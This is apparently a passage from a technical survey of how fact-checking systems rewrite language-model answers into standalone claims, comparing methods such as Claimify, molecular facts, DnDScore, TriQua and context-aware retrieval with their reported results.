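| "Ruth Calder designed the footbridge in Tarnby, and her brother Owen Calder designed the road bridge." | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Ruth Calder designed the footbridge in Tarnby." "Owen Calder designed the road bridge [in Tarnby]." "Owen Calder is Ruth Calder's brother." |
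| "Hers is a charming structure that opened in 1904, seven years before his." | "Hers opened in 1904, seven years before his." | "Ruth Calder's footbridge opened in 1904, seven years before Owen Calder's road bridge." | "[Ruth Calder's footbridge in Tarnby] opened in 1904." "[Ruth Calder's footbridge in Tarnby] opened seven years before [Owen Calder's road bridge in Tarnby]." |
| "Calder died in 1931." | Unchanged | Cannot be disambiguated | None |

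"Hers" is easy to resolve because Ruth is the only woman in the answer and designed only one bridge. But "Calder" could be either sibling, and neither the question nor the earlier sentences make clear which. A rewriter that had to choose might write "Ruth Calder died in 1931". If the source gave that date for Ruth, a checker would accept the claim, even though "Calder" might have referred to Owen.

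Declining avoids this mistake but leaves the third sentence unchecked. The short Tarnby article used earlier supports all five claims in the table, so the answer would score 100%. But the article doesn't mention anyone's death, so it doesn't support the third sentence, whichever Calder that sentence refers to.

When a sentence has two possible readings, a better approach would be to check both against the source. If the source supports both or neither, the ambiguity doesn't affect the verdict. If it supports only one, the system should report the sentence as unclear, because the fault is in the answer and a rewriter can't fix it.

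### Training a small model

Claimify produces at least seven outputs for every sentence that reaches the last stage, and Metropolitansky and Larson tested it with GPT-4o, a large commercial model. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do similar work in a single call per sentence. The model receives the question, the sentence and the two sentences on either side. It then works through four steps:

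1. It keeps only the part of the sentence that someone could check.
2. It rewrites that part to stand alone, or returns "cannot be decontextualized".
3. It lists relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, order in time and who said what.
4. It splits the rewritten sentence into claims.

The third step is meant to prevent errors like the one about Tokyo and Mount Fuji, where splitting the sentence removed a false "because".

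In training, the model first learned to imitate about 13,700 examples from a Llama model 50 times its size. It then practised on about 2,300 passages with known factuality labels. Its reward depended on correct formatting, on whether its claims led a separate checker to the right verdict, and on quality, as scored by a judge model that also looked for unfounded additions.

Rewarding correct verdicts should discourage the model from quietly fixing mistakes. If the model corrects a false passage, the checker will accept the corrected claims, so the verdict on the passage will be wrong and the reward will fall.

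Magomere and colleagues tested the model on four sets of biographical text, on a general-knowledge set called FELM, and on long Copilot answers. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a system identifies supported and unsupported text. The biography column averages four tests, and the last column averages all six:

| Model that writes the claims | Biographies | FELM | Copilot answers | All six tests |
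|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained | 76.0 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 8B, same prompt, no training | 71.6 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 8B, VeriScore's prompt | 74.7 | 67.9 | 52.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 70B, same prompt, no training | 76.1 | 65.8 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama 405B, same prompt, no training | 74.4 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 71.1 |

The small trained model has the best overall average, slightly ahead of models many times its size. But training helped only on the biographies, which are the same kind of text as the training passages. On the other two tests, the model did slightly worse than it did without this training. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap rewriter for one kind of text, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds.

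These scores also measure the whole system, so they can't show how much of the gain came from better rewriting rather than better splitting. In a separate check, three of the researchers rated claims without knowing which method had produced them. The trained model beat the 405-billion-parameter one on most of the qualities they rated, which included clarity and completeness.

### When the rewriter changes the answer

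The main objection to rewriting is that the checker evaluates the rewritten claim instead of the answer's original wording. Suppose an answer contains the sentences "Ruth Calder designed the Tarnby footbridge. It opened in 1911." The second sentence is wrong, because it was the road bridge that opened in 1911. A rewriter may correct the mistake by producing "The Tarnby road bridge opened in 1911". The checker then accepts the corrected claim, and the error in the answer goes unreported.

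Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed a system called HallDetect to avoid this. Its instructions tell a small language model to copy claims exactly as written, even if they seem wrong or contradictory, and not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" them. An entailment model then compares each claim with pieces of the source, which range from the whole document to single sentences. The score of a claim *c* is

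score(*c*) = maxₖ *P*(*k* entails *c*) − maxₖ *P*(*k* contradicts *c*),

where *k* is a piece of the source. The software finds the best supporting piece and the most contradictory piece separately. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer.

Copying the claim word for word keeps the error about 1911 visible, but it also keeps the pronoun "It". The instructions ask for "standalone sentences exactly as stated", but "It opened in 1911" doesn't stand alone, and replacing "It" would change the wording. Oukelmoun and colleagues themselves say that the main bottleneck is pronouns separated from what they refer to, because these produce false contradictions.

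The Tarnby prices show how this could happen. The sentence about the footbridge strongly supports the correct claim "It cost £3,000". The sentence about the road bridge, read alone, appears to contradict the claim because it gives a different price for "it". If both probabilities are close to 1, the score is close to zero. The incorrect claim "It cost £11,000" would get about the same score because the two sentences would swap roles.

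Naming the footbridge in the claim would help only partly, because the single sentence about the road bridge would still begin with "It". Fixing that would require adding context to the source pieces too.

HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the news summaries that were unfaithful to their source, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Missing context probably explains only some of these false alarms, because the system is designed to flag an answer for one bad claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare copied claims with rewritten ones, so their results don't show that copying works better.

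### How often rewriters alter a claim

Better evidence on how often rewriting goes wrong comes from Metropolitansky and Larson, who had GPT-4o judge whether extracted claims followed from the question, the original sentence and its context. This was true of 99.2% of claims from VeriScore, 99.0% from Claimify, 96.6% from SAFE and 89.1% from DnD, which splits and rewrites in a single prompt. The risk therefore depends heavily on the method. With DnD, about one claim in nine contained something that the answer did not establish.

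The best two scores may be slightly too high. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted three claims and wrongly rejected two. With that error rate, its judgements can't reliably distinguish a score of 99% from one of 97%.

The most common faults were added outside knowledge and bad inferences. One claim referred to "NASA's Curiosity rover", although the answer never mentioned NASA. The addition is true, but it could make a citation check fail if the cited passage doesn't mention NASA either. Another answer said that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, which was built for the 1889 World's Fair. The extracted claim placed those critics at the fair.

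*MiniCheck* provides the strongest argument for leaving claims as written. Rewriting them did not improve any checker's average accuracy in its tests, but the documents in those tests often supplied the missing context. Copying a claim unchanged is riskier when the evidence is a short span or describes several similar people or things.

### Giving the context to the checker instead

A third option is to leave the claim as written and show the checker the question and the full answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, using 1,738 claims from Japanese chatbot answers. Each model first judged a claim using the relevant source passage and a reference date. It then judged the claim again with the question and answer added, and with instructions to use them only to work out what the claim referred to.

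With the surrounding answer included, the four open models' macro-F1 fell from 0.67–0.75 to 0.33–0.37, and they labelled far more claims as supported. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of claims as supported without the answer and 93% with it. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the models treated the answer as evidence for the claim. The commercial models' scores fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.76 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 5.

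The test could show the harm of extra context more easily than the benefit, because a model had already rewritten the claims to resolve pronouns and partial names. The result is still a good reason not to give a small checker the full answer. Extra context does less harm to a strong checker, so the full answer may be worth including when claims contain unresolved pronouns.

With a small checker, rewriting is probably the safer choice, as long as the original wording stays attached to each claim. The rewriter should see the question and the answer but not the source. Otherwise it might read an ambiguous "Calder" as whichever sibling fits the source, and the claim would pass the check because of the rewriter's choice. A second model can compare each rewrite with the answer before the checker compares it with the source. If the rewriter puts its additions in brackets, the second model can see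 which words to examine.

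## How much context to add

A rewriter that keeps an answer's meaning must still decide how much context to add. In the answer about the footbridge in Tarnby, "It cost £3,000" could become "The bridge cost £3,000", but that is too vague because the town has two bridges. "The Tarnby footbridge cost £3,000" is enough. "The Tarnby footbridge, which Ruth Calder designed and which opened in 1904, cost £3,000" is also true, but a source supports it only if it gives the designer and the year as well as the price. If the answer cites the town's accounts, which list only the price, a checker will reject the long version, and an editor may then delete a correct price.

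Adding context works against splitting an answer into atomic facts. Splitting lets a checker show which piece of the answer is wrong, but each added detail puts another piece back into the fact being checked. There is also no natural smallest piece. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York splits into one claim per state, but that further splitting could extract "California exists".

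### Molecular facts

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes a unit slightly larger than an atomic fact. In its example, one atomic fact from a model's text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, is "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because evidence about another woman with that name could appear to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this, but also adding her date of birth and club would be too much, since few documents about her give the date.

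A molecular fact meets two criteria. Let *c* be an atomic fact from an answer and *m* a rewritten version of it.

1. **Decontextuality.** Read alone, *m* means what *c* means in the answer. This is the same requirement as in Choi and colleagues' definition.
2. **Minimality.** Among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the rewriter should choose the one that the most documents fully support:

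*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)|, over all *m* in *M*.

Here *M* is the set of acceptable rewrites, *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*, and |*E*(*m*)| is the number of those documents.

The formula penalizes needless detail because any document that supports a claim with an added detail also supports the claim without it, so adding a detail can shrink *E*(*m*) but never enlarge it. The formula also helps to choose between details. Gunjal and Durrett's example is Jason Martin, whom a rewriter could describe as a "rugby player" or as a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys. Either may be enough to identify him, but more documents are likely to support "rugby player."

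However, the formula can't choose between rewrites of a false claim, because no document supports any version of the claim and every rewrite scores zero. A rewriter can't identify false claims in advance, so in practice it has to guess which details documents about the person usually include.

A citation check has only one source, so the count can only be 0 or 1, and the formula favors whichever rewrite that source supports. This is harmless if all the candidates mean the same thing, but it is another reason to keep the source hidden from the rewriter.

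Minimality also applies to evidence. Sentences in fact-checking articles often contain pronouns, and *From Articles to Premises* (2026) follows the same principle when rewriting these sentences so that fact-checkers can reuse them as evidence for other claims.

### Finding the right detail in two stages

Gunjal and Durrett produce molecular facts with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model:

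1. **Identify the ambiguity.** The model names the main subject of the claim and lists, from its own knowledge, other people or things with the same name. It then picks the type of detail that would tell them apart, such as occupation, year of birth or location. If it knows of only one candidate, it returns "None".
2. **Rewrite the claim.** The model receives the claim, the answer it came from and the chosen type of detail. It replaces pronouns and partial names, and adds a short description of that type if the claim needs one.

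For a claim about David Heyman, for instance, the model should recall both a film producer and the chairman of a British health agency. Both men are British, so the model should distinguish them by occupation and write "David Heyman, the film producer". A claim about Ruth Bader Ginsburg needs no added description because her name already identifies her.

The first stage depends on what the model learned in training, so it should work better for famous people than for obscure ones. It would probably not detect that Tarnby had two bridge designers called Calder. Gunjal and Durrett also assume that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, which is true of the biographies they tested but less likely in a news story.

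### When extra context hides a correct fact

Gunjal and Durrett ran a controlled experiment on 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers to find out how often extra context could cause trouble. They compared a simple prompt that rewrites an atomic fact to stand alone with the revision prompt from SAFE, which adds less context. They did not include molecular facts.

1. They split each answer into atomic facts and rewrote each fact in both ways.
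2. An entailment model looked for rewrites that also contained another of the answer's atomic facts. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". The rewrite also contains the fact that the album is a compilation.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an article that supported the answer's other facts but left out the extra one. In the Blackpink case, the article had to give the release date without calling the album a compilation.
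4. A checker compared the original fact and the rewrite with this article. If it accepted the original and rejected the rewrite, the added context had made a supported fact look unsupported.
5. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and decided whether the addition was needed.

| Share of the 812 claims | Simple prompt | SAFE's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite contains an extra fact that an article could leave out | 23.4% | 8.5% |
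| The checker accepts the original and rejects the rewrite | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| The extra fact is also needless, according to people | 9.6% | 1.7% |

The difference between the last two rows consists mostly of additions that the claim needed. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is unclear until the rewriter adds "In the US". If the evidence doesn't mention the US, the checker is right to reject the rewrite.

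Even a low rate matters because answers contain many claims. An answer with five sentences and three claims in each has 15 claims. If the problem affects each claim independently, the chance of at least one needless addition of this kind is about 23% with SAFE's prompt and 78% with the simple prompt.

These rates show how many claims are vulnerable, not how often checks go wrong. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the articles specifically to leave out the extra fact, whereas a real article about the album might well call it a compilation. On the other hand, the experiment counts only additions that match another atomic fact in the same answer, so it would miss details the rewriter added from outside the answer, such as "NASA's" in a claim about the Curiosity rover.

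A judge model that checks for unfounded additions has the opposite weakness, because it misses details that are supported but unnecessary. Magomere and colleagues had their judge check both whether each claim has enough qualifiers and whether it adds anything that is not in the question, context or sentence. The second check would catch "NASA's" if the answer never mentioned the agency. It would miss "compilation", because that detail comes from the answer.

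### Testing the claims on namesakes

Gunjal and Durrett's other experiment looked at the opposite risk, that a claim has too little context. They took 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's collection of biographies of people with shared names. A checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. For a supported claim, the checker was correct only if it accepted the claim based on the right person's page and no other. For an unsupported claim, it had to reject the claim against every page.

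| Version of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three kinds of rewriting improved accuracy, so missing context did harm here. The simple prompt was the most accurate overall, while molecular facts did best on unsupported claims. The percentages imply that 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported. The checker correctly rejected 45 of these when they were rewritten as molecular facts and 39 when they were rewritten with the simple prompt. That difference of six claims could easily be chance, and so could the simple prompt's overall lead of 11 claims. No method did well on the unsupported claims, since the checker still wrongly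 accepted more than 60% of them.

The types of error show the trade-off more clearly. These are shares of all 726 claims:

| Version of the claim | Supported claim matches several namesakes | Supported claim matches only the wrong person | Supported claim matches nobody | Unsupported claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 16.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| Simple prompt | 7.9% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
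| SAFE's prompt | 12.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Molecular fact | 9.2% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 9.8% |

Adding context made a claim less likely to match several people, but more likely to match nobody. With the simple prompt, the first kind of error fell by 8.3 points and the second rose by 2.1, so adding context reduced errors overall. Molecular facts had the highest rate of matching nobody, at 4.8%, even though their minimality is meant to preserve as much support as possible. Some of these errors may be the checker's, but the result provides no evidence that molecular facts are easier to confirm than the simple prompt's rewrites.

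The best evidence that molecular facts are more minimal comes from a small manual check of 25 claims. As molecular facts, 13 were minimal, meaning that they were unambiguous and had no needless additions, compared with 6 using SAFE's prompt and 4 using the simple one. SAFE's prompt never added anything needless but left 19 claims ambiguous. The simple prompt made needless additions to 14.

The simple prompt scored highest overall despite adding so much, probably because the checker had Wikipedia pages about the people in the biographies. Many of the added details would have been on those pages too. If the checker had only a single quoted sentence, the same additions would lower the score far more, as they did in Hirsch and colleagues' tests of short spans.

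The three methods also differed in what they added. According to an entailment model, any two methods produced equivalent rewrites of the same claim in only 27% to 36% of cases.

Every method did poorly when a biography changed subject partway through. If several sentences describe one Dick Hanley and the next draws on facts about another, a rewriter that relies on the earlier sentences will describe the wrong man. In a test with GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply after the change, and two of the rewriting methods did worse than unedited atomic facts. Molecular facts did better, but were still far less accurate than rewrites made with correct descriptions of the people from Wikipedia.

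### Checking the fact, using the standalone claim as context

A checker can also receive both the original claim and its rewritten version. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) point out in *DNDSCORE* that a rewritten claim often contains several facts, so it is unclear which one the checker should judge. Suppose a model writes that Quentin Tarantino was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The atomic fact "He was a director" is true. If a rewriter turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the checker will reject the whole claim because of the date, even though he was a director.

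Their method has two steps:

1. A prompt called DnD makes GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split a sentence and rewrite the pieces in one go. The output is a list of pairs, each with an atomic fact and its standalone version.
2. The checker receives the source, the standalone version labelled as context, and the atomic fact. It has to decide only whether the atomic fact is true.

The DnDScore is the share of facts that pass. Its checker needs about 14% more input text than FActScore's, which uses only the atomic fact.

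Wanner and colleagues tested this on biographies by 12 language models, using the Wikipedia page of the person as the source, and on long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The table gives the percentage of facts that passed:

| What the checker judged | Biographies | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact alone | 35.9 | 70.4 |
| Standalone claim alone | 47.7 | 77.9 |
| Atomic fact, with the standalone claim as context | 51.6 | 90.8 |

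An example from the biographies shows why the checker needs both versions. The checker accepted the atomic fact "She wrote for the school's newspaper", so FActScore wrongly counted it as supported. The checker rejected the standalone version, "Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University", which is false. Given both versions, it also rejected the atomic fact, because "the school" now meant Wesleyan.

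The other example is "He began his wrestling career", from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The checker accepted this too. The standalone version added that he was also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is the name of a different wrestler, so the checker rejected it. When given both versions, the checker accepted the atomic fact. This was also correct, because Guerrera did begin a wrestling career and the wrong name is a separate mistake.

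In both cases, the checker accepted the atomic fact and rejected the standalone claim, yet the right answers differ. "Wesleyan University" determines what the fact means, while the false name only adds a detail about a man the claim already identifies. DnDScore works if the checker can distinguish these situations, but the prompt contains no instructions for this. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make mistakes when it accepts a fact despite wrong context. They found this combination of verdicts in only 3% of cases, some of which, like Guerrera's, were correct.

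### Why most verdicts became more favorable

Adding the standalone claim as context changed 16.97% of the verdicts on atomic facts in the biographies. Almost all of these changes, 16.50% of the total, were from unsupported to supported. Only 0.48% went the other way. When the checker judged the standalone claim alone, 16.25% of verdicts became favorable and 3.26% became unfavorable. (Wanner and colleagues give the total as 19.11%, but the two figures add up to 19.51%.)

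Replacing pronouns explains many of the favorable changes. For example, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same statement when it named Susan Sarandon. A pronoun had been replaced in 48.5% of the standalone claims whose verdicts became favorable, compared with 11.8% of those whose verdicts became unfavorable.

The choice of sources also matters. Each biography was about one person, and the checker had that person's Wikipedia page, so adding context could expose little false support. The Hannah-Jones case was possible because the unclear phrase referred to a school and not to her. Checking biographies of namesakes against all the namesakes' pages would probably produce more unfavorable changes.

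Another possible explanation is that the checker sometimes treated the context as evidence. The standalone claim usually repeats the atomic fact, so a checker that treats the context as true will accept the fact regardless of what the source says. Niwa and colleagues suspected the same of the open models in their test. Wanner and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small enough for this to be a concern.

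The 90.8% score on the long answers adds to the suspicion. The reference documents in that data came from people, models or random selection, and answers should do badly against the random ones. A simple test would be to rerun the check without the source. If most facts still passed, the checker would be relying on the context.

Wanner and colleagues asked a person to examine 100 claims from the long answers for which the checker had given the atomic fact and the standalone claim different verdicts. The annotator agreed with the checker's verdict on 16% of the atomic facts, 77% of the standalone claims, and 76% of the atomic facts with context. The annotator also thought 54% of the atomic facts contained enough information to judge, compared with 88% of the standalone claims.

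This is good evidence that most of the changed verdicts were corrections, but it doesn't suggest that DnDScore is better than checking the standalone claim, since the two did equally well. The sample also favors a lenient checker. If most of the changes were towards "supported", and most of them were right, a checker that accepted everything would have done well too.

### A higher score is not a more accurate one

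A factuality score depends on how a system divides the answer into claims and how much context it adds to them. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 300 answers to medical questions after splitting them in different ways. With GPT-4o as the checker, the average score was 32% with FActScore's claims, 70% with its own and 82% with VeriScore's.

Missing context was one reason for the low score. Huang and colleagues examined three answers by hand. Of the 75 claims that FActScore extracted from them, 28% depended on context they did not include, and 23% had lost a condition or modifier. For example, one sentence told a patient that the doctor might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare. FActScore extracted "The tests are rare", which the sentence did not say. Huang and colleagues' own method, which gives the model examples and instructions for medical text,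 produced no claims that depended on missing context, but 10% of its claims had still lost a condition.

VeriScore's score is higher for a different reason. It extracted 3.9 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for Huang and colleagues' method, and found nothing to check in 15% of the answers. Leaving out claims that are hard to confirm raises a score without making the answer more accurate.

Repeating a claim can also raise a score. When Wanner and colleagues rewrote whole sentences before splitting them, the added context became extra atomic facts. "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" could appear once for every sentence about him and pass each time. Rewriting before splitting, with the standalone sentence as context, produced the highest score on biographies, 61.5%.

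Scores can still be useful for comparing models if the same method produces all of them. Switching from FActScore to DnDScore with the DnD claims raised the scores of all 12 models but didn't change their order. To show that a method is more accurate in absolute terms, researchers have to compare its verdicts with human verdicts, as Gunjal and Durrett did.

### Facts with separate qualifiers

DnDScore separates a fact from its context, but it does not report whether the context is wrong. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) describes a more detailed check, with a separate verdict on each part. The method turns an answer into question-and-answer pairs, each covering one relation between an action and something involved in it. The pairs that the source does not support show where the error is.

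Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, a paper from August 2026, use a similar idea to keep conditions attached to a fact. A simple fact is a triple with a subject, a relation and an object. A more complex fact is a triple with one or more qualifiers:

((subject, relation, object), {(*q*₁, *v*₁), …, (*q*ₘ, *v*ₘ)}),

where each *q* is a label, such as "time", and each *v* is its value. Here *m* is the number of qualifiers. Their example is the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". The triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million). One qualifier gives the year and another excludes the overseas departments.

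The checker sees the whole fact and lists any parts that the source does not support. The triple counts as one unit and so does each qualifier, and the software counts repeated units only once. The score is then

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units.

If a source gave the same population for 2025, a checker that judged whole sentences would score the French claim 0 out of 1. TriQua would give it 2 out of 3 and mark the year as the error.

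Partial credit makes sense when a qualifier adds an extra detail, but it can be too generous when the detail identifies the subject. Suppose a system records the wrong Tarnby price as (the Tarnby bridge, cost, £11,000) with the qualifier (designer, Ruth Calder). The source gives that price for Owen's bridge, so the checker might reject only the designer and give half marks to a false claim. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger's instructions reduce this risk by putting identifying details in the subject, as in "The fire at the chemical plant in China's Fujian province". If the subject were "Ruth Calder's footbridge in Tarnby", the whole triple would correctly fail.

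### Does TriQua ease the trade-off?

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger first tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies whose atomic facts people had already labelled. They compared TriQua with VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside its sentences, and RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. Across five checkers, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0, and RefChecker's by 8.5 to 10.1.

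The improvement is small, and the test favors TriQua. The human score is the share of atomic facts that are supported, so a method that counts small units is more likely to match it than one that counts whole sentences. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored each TriQua fact as a whole, the average error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so the advantage over VeriScore comes from partial credit.

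A second test looked at the claims themselves. Two judge models decided whether each claim followed from the text and whether it stood alone. These are the results for 200 long GPT-4 answers on varied subjects, with one figure from each judge:

| Method | Claim follows from the text | Claim stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9%, 90.6% | 91.3%, 92.4% |
| VeriScore | 97.0%, 95.7% | 98.0%, 96.8% |
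| TriQua | 98.5%, 98.1% | 95.4%, 94.2% |

TriQua clearly improves on plain triples, which lose too much of a complex sentence. It adds less context than VeriScore and leaves more references unclear, so its claims stand alone less often. But VeriScore's claims more often contain something that the text does not establish, and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger noticed that VeriScore sometimes added too much context.

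TriQua does make one part of the trade-off easier, because a system can keep a date or condition with less risk. If that detail is wrong, the checker can point to it without rejecting the whole fact. Deciding how much context to add to identify a person or thing is as hard as before. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger did not test TriQua on namesakes or compare it with molecular facts or DnDScore.

Their last test used 1,590 short claims that came with evidence. With all five models, a checker given the original, unsplit claim did better than TriQua, by 0.3 to 4.1 points of macro-F1. TriQua usually did better than the other two splitting methods. Partial credit could not help TriQua, because each claim needed a single verdict and one rejected part was enough to fail the whole claim.

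Liu, Thoma and Rettinger examined 50 claims that TriQua rejected but that both the label and the direct check marked as supported. In 23 cases, the original claim or its label was flawed, often because the claim went beyond the evidence, so TriQua's rejection was arguably right. In 20, TriQua was too strict about a reasonable paraphrase or inference. In only four did it represent the claim incorrectly. When a short claim is already clear and its evidence is available, checking it whole is simpler than splitting it and at least as accurate, and a system can split only the claims that fail this check.

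## Keeping context in retrieved passages and in the answer

Rewriting and splitting start from a finished answer. Before that point, a system can also give the model source passages that name their subject, or have the model write sentences that name theirs.

Most systems that answer from large document collections use retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages of up to a few hundred tokens, a search program picks the passages that best match the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The splitting can remove context before the model reads anything. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024), a passage from a financial filing reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." It gives neither the company nor the quarter, so a search for ACME Corp's growth in the second quarter of 2023 may miss it.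 Even if the search finds it, a reader who follows a citation to that passage can't tell whose revenue grew.

### Replacing pronouns in the documents

One remedy is to rewrite the documents before anyone searches them. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, had GPT-4o mini replace pronouns and abbreviations with the names they stood for. In a passage on gravity, "GR" became "general relativity" and "it" became "the basketball". A very small Llama model was then asked which space-time path looks like a curved line in space. Given the original passage, it answered "a basketball thrown from the ground"; given the rewritten one, it answered "ballistic trajectory", which is correct.

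Search hardly improved overall. Jang and colleagues tested eight embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. Each model's average score rose by between 0 and 0.006.

The effect on answers was larger, at least on two of the three datasets. The table gives percentages before and after the rewriting:

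| Model that answers | Belebele, accuracy | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 81.2 → 83.9 | 64.4 → 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 88.3 → 91.3 | 55.8 → 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 78.0 → 85.8 | 29.7 → 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.2 → 90.2 | 39.8 → 79.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 26.3 → 30.7 | 51.9 → 62.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 54.1 → 54.7 | 76.5 → 84.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 85.0 → 85.1 | 40.8 → 44.0 |

On the third dataset, BoolQ, no model gained more than 0.3 points. On SQuAD, the larger Llama and Qwen models gained far more than the smaller ones, although Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more. A gain of 40 points seems too large to come from resolving pronouns alone. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer scores badly. The rewriting may have changed how the models phrased their answers as well as how often those answers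 were right.

The study measured search and answer accuracy, but not whether the cited sources supported the claims. Rewriting the documents, unlike rewriting a claim, also risks adding errors to the text that answers draw on. If GPT-4o mini replaces "it" with the wrong name, any later answer that uses the document can repeat the mistake, and a checker that reads the same rewritten document will accept it.

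### Repairing passages after splitting

Xu, Xu and Yuan (2025), in *CLAP*, use rewritten text only for searching and leave the passage itself alone. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model divides each passage into chunks on a single topic. This helps with passages that change subject, such as one that gives the cost of treating a dog for heartworm and then turns to a cruise to the Bahamas.
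2. In the same prompt, the model replaces pronouns and vague phrases in each chunk, since the split may have separated them from the names they refer to.
3. The model writes several questions that each chunk could answer.
4. An embedding model compares the user's question with the original passage and with each of the invented questions.
5. The software combines the results and ranks the original passages.

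The score of a passage *p* for a question *q* is

score(*q*, *p*) = *α* · sim(*q*, *p*) + (1 − *α*) · maxₗ sim(*q*, *ψ*ₗ),

where sim is the similarity between two texts, *ψ*ₗ is one of the questions invented for the passage, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1.

On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages, CLAP raised the nDCG of a word-matching search program from 38.0 to 47.4 (out of 100). It raised the nDCG of SimLM, a strong embedding model, only from 59.0 to 59.8. These gains come from all of CLAP's steps together, so they don't show how much repairing the pronouns contributed.

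Xu, Xu and Yuan measured only retrieval. Their system returns the original passage, so an answer can still quote it exactly, but any "it" in the passage is as unclear to the reader as before. The repair also can't supply a name that appears earlier on the web page, because the model's input is only the passage.

### Indexing sentences that already stand alone

Searching rewritten text is an older idea. In 2021, Choi and colleagues ran their T5 rewriter over 868,000 sentences from about 7,000 Wikipedia articles, and it changed about 60% of them. For example, it added "George H.W." and "of the United States" to "Bush was widely seen as a 'pragmatic caretaker' president". Searching these sentences found answers almost as often as searching 100-word passages, with about a tenth of the computation. However, a result counted as correct if it contained the answer's words, even if the sentence was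 about something else, so the test didn't measure whether the sentences supported the answers.

*Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) split all of English Wikipedia into 257 million propositions, averaging 11 words each. A proposition states one fact, can't be split further and includes the context needed to understand it. In the article on the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, "the tower" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". GPT-4 wrote the propositions for 42,000 passages, and a smaller model trained on these wrote the rest.

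The table gives the share of questions for which the answer was in the first five passages found, averaged over five datasets:

| Search model | Searching passages | Searching sentences | Searching propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 34.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Contriever | 43.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| DPR | 57.3% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| GTR | 65.2% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

Searching propositions worked best with every search model, though the gain was small for DPR and GTR, which were trained on question-passage pairs. Searching ordinary sentences, which are shorter than passages but have no added context, gave about half of the total gain. Propositions are even shorter than sentences, so the table can't show how much of the remaining gain comes from naming the subject.

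With GTR and five passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 36.0% to 38.7%. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not measure support for citations, but their software linked each proposition to the passage it came from, which a citation needs.

That link is important because the rewriting is not perfect. In a manual check of 445 propositions from the smaller model, 1.3% were not fully supported by the passage, and 3.1% still did not stand alone. At those rates, the whole collection would contain over 3 million propositions that go beyond Wikipedia and about 8 million with missing context. A system that showed propositions to readers as evidence would sometimes attribute claims to Wikipedia that it doesn't contain.

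### Adding a description, or embedding before splitting

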